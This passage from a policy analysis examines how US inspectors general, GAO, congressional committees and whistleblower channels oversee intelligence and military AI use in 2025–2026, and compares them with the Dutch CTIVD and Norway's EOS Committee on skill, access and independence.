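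But other departments have become less cooperative. Overseers can lose access without any change in the law if officials no longer fear them. The Department of Homeland Security delayed or denied its inspector general's requests more than 20 times in six months of 2025. In March 2026, that inspector general complained to Congress that the department's "intransigence" was impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications, according to Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability*. A GAO employee told NOTUS that the office had not started "a couple jobs" because they would have gone nowhere.

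Good evidence also suggests that some independence remains. In September 2026 Platte Moring, whom Trump appointed as the Pentagon's inspector general, published a report on the war in Iran with two others. *Inspectors General Live!* (Goldsmith 2026) notes that the report contained facts the administration had withheld, some of which contradicted the public account of the war. Goldsmith still considers inspectors general weaker overall, but the Pentagon inspector general's office, which is best placed to examine military AI, is evidently willing to publish unwelcome facts.

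### Police powers for the intelligence inspector general

House Republicans want to strengthen the inspector general who covers the intelligence agencies as a group. The *Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill that Representative Rick Crawford introduced in June, would give the office law enforcement authority. At other departments, this authority lets investigators make arrests, carry firearms and execute search warrants. The House Intelligence Committee, which Crawford chairs, put the same change in its annual intelligence bill.

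The sponsors mainly argue for parity. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Crawford, Grassley Act to Provide IC Inspector General with Critical Law Enforcement* (2026), Senator Chuck Grassley calls the present arrangement a loophole because other Cabinet-level inspectors general already have these powers. Federal News Network reported that Christopher Fox, the intelligence community's inspector general, told the committee that such authority could have exposed past intelligence abuses sooner, preserved evidence and protected whistleblowers.

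The proposal seems to have drawn little public criticism. The closest objection was to a separate anti-fraud bill, which many House Democrats opposed partly because they feared it would give the administration more political influence over inspectors general (Newhouse, 2026, *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence*).

The same worry applies here because Fox was a senior adviser to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, before becoming inspector general. CREW adds that in 2025 Gabbard fired a key lawyer in the inspector general's office and installed an adviser there who reported directly to her. Investigators with police powers could protect a whistleblower, but under a compliant inspector general they could also try to identify one. The Senate Intelligence Committee lists no matching provision in its own bill, which would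 instead confirm that the Director has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers.

In overseeing AI, the new powers would help mainly if someone destroyed a log or lied about a test. They would not help Fox's staff work out whether a model misinterprets a dialect, or give the office a technical connection to the records outside ODNI that it cannot reach.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators with enough skill and access may still have little reason to look for problems. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for Congress to watch the agencies. In a "police patrol", legislators routinely check a sample of an agency's work. With a "fire alarm", they set up ways for other people to complain, and act when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded, according to Malik and colleagues, that legislators sensibly prefer alarms because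 patrols take a lot of time and effort. Most patrols find nothing that would interest a voter, whereas someone who raises an alarm has already done the searching and will be grateful for help.

Legislators have even less incentive to oversee intelligence. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), Amy Zegart, another political scientist, blames much of the intelligence committees' weakness on Congress itself. Few people choose a candidate for their work on intelligence, few organised groups lobby for better oversight, and members cannot publicise most of what they learn. Other committees keep much of the power over intelligence spending. House rules limit how long members may serve on the intelligence committee, so many leave once they have learned the subject.

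If this account is right, Congress will demand answers after the bombing of a school but will not pay anyone to check 300 ordinary target nominations. Its conduct so far fits that prediction.

Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, works badly when few people can see the problem. People seldom find out that software has wrongly flagged them, and an analyst may see the output without knowing it is wrong. FBI staff who used the unlogged filter, for example, had little reason to think it broke the rules.

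Suppose that insiders at the imaginary agency notice one in 20 of its 1,000 faulty decisions a year and report one in ten of those they notice. The overseer will receive five complaints. Six full-time reviewers checking a random sample would expect to find three faults, at far greater cost. But insiders can report only the faults they can see, so subtle omissions in AI-drafted summaries may never produce a complaint, however common they are. If fear of reprisal halves the number of people willing to report, the overseer will receive only two or three complaints.

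Alarms are most useful when a patrol follows, because a complaint about one model version tells reviewers which files to read next.

Malik and colleagues would combine the two methods, with their 72-hour notice as the alarm and the committee's questioning of officials as the patrol. A dated notice would give the committee less work than an open-ended search, and a committee that ignored one would have to explain itself if the operation went wrong. Malik and colleagues leave open whether this would overcome legislators' weak incentives.

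### What whistleblowers add

Warnings about a secret programme usually have to come from an employee or contractor. Under existing law, someone in an intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the person who made it may go to the committees directly, but must first get instructions on how to do so securely.

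An official can therefore delay a complaint by delaying the instructions. The Senate Intelligence Committee would require inspectors general to provide them within seven days, a small change but a useful one if a faulty model is still being used to choose targets.

The law also excludes disagreements about policy. An engineer who reports that officials hid a failed test has a strong case, but one who objects that an 8% error rate is too high for lethal targeting may be told that this is a policy judgement, especially if no rule sets a maximum.

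Complaint channels can also become overloaded. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) examined the committee that handles allegations against inspectors general. In four and a half years, the committee received 16,245 complaints, which led to 460 cases for review and 15 completed investigation reports. Many of the complaints may have been groundless or misdirected, but with about one case for every 35 complaints, much depends on who sorts them. At an office that covers intelligence, that person would need to recognise that a changed threshold, reported in a dull message, could affect thousands of decisions.

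The Integrity Committee belongs to a council of inspectors general that also runs a website where whistleblowers can report wrongdoing. In 2025 the White House budget office cut off the council's money (Daily Herald, *Trump administration moves to defund inspector general watchdog group*) and later released only a fraction of it. A House bill would abolish the council. The bill's supporters cite GAO's finding that the committee often missed requirements in its investigations (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*). That criticism is fair, but the bill would move some of the council's work to the White House office that cut off its money.

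Whistleblowers depend heavily on an inspector general's independence. Michael Atkinson, who warned in 2019 that nobody was prioritizing AI oversight, also told Congress that year about a whistleblower's complaint concerning Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020. CBPP (2025), a policy research group, argues that weakening the oversight offices deters people from reporting wrongdoing. This is very plausible, though nobody can count the reports that employees were too afraid to make.

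### What a new Congress can change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) argues that they should demand answers about what it calls an assault on the intelligence community.

Incentives will change at once, because a party that opposes the president gains more from investigating the executive than the president's own party does. Its committee chairs will be able to call hearings, and its majorities can back them with subpoenas. Representative Adam Smith lacked that power when he complained about the military's use of AI in Iran. NOTUS has reported that some agencies refuse to answer GAO inquiries that began with Democratic members. From January, committee chairs can make those requests, and agencies may find the chairs harder to ignore.

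Each chamber also divides money among its own committees, so the new majorities can hire technologists without the president's agreement. Congress can reduce a lack of skill by itself more easily than a lack of access or independence, at least among its own staff.

Access and independence are harder to change. A new law needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber, although Congress can improve its chances by putting a provision in the annual defence bill. ODNI's restrictions on GAO will stay in force unless the Director relaxes them or Congress overrides them by statute. The Senate can reject a nominee for inspector general, but it cannot choose one or make the president fill a vacancy. Even the legal time limit on acting inspectors general is weak. GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* reported in September 2026 that acting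 service in the Education Department's inspector general post had exceeded the limit.

New majorities that want to embarrass a president may also prefer investigating one terrible strike to auditing how often officers catch bad AI recommendations. Both are worth doing, but only the audit would show how often officers miss bad recommendations. Their interest in oversight may fade once one party controls both Congress and the White House again.

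### Comparing overseers

A fair test would compare the findings of two oversight bodies with the same access but different levels of skill. The respondents to Interface's survey probably include such a pair, since some can analyse the logs they receive and at least one cannot. But the survey is anonymous and does not link the answers to each body's findings.

A rougher comparison, between GAO and the Dutch CTIVD, suggests that access matters more than the number of specialists. GAO's science and technology team has more than 100 people, while the entire CTIVD has 30. Yet the CTIVD, which can search the services' systems, found that too many people had access to bulk data, while GAO's review of responsible AI relied mainly on documents and officials' answers. But the two bodies were studying different subjects, and the CTIVD has its own technical unit. GAO also worked from documents at civilian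 agencies, where secrecy was less of an obstacle.

Norway's oversight body, the EOS Committee, had enough skill, access and independence to find a problem and publish it, but it could not make the government accept its view of the law. The committee found more than once that the military intelligence service was buying metadata without a clear legal basis, and concluded that the practice was unlawful. The defence ministry eventually responded by applying the rules for openly available information to the purchases. Interface notes that the committee publicly disputes whether those rules can cover them.

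The evidence does not show whether skill, access or independence is the tightest limit on overseers in general, but it is clearer for some particular bodies. Access is the tightest limit on GAO's work inside the intelligence agencies, because ODNI's rules deny it the most relevant records. For congressional committees, the tightest limit is probably willingness to act, since a majority can already hire experts and demand documents. The intelligence community's inspector general lacks a technical connection to most records and has had an adviser in the office who reported to the Director, and it is hard to tell which is the greater handicap. The CTIVD is reasonably strong on all three but has not published an error rate for any AI tool, so even a well-equipped overseer may need an explicit instruction to measure one.
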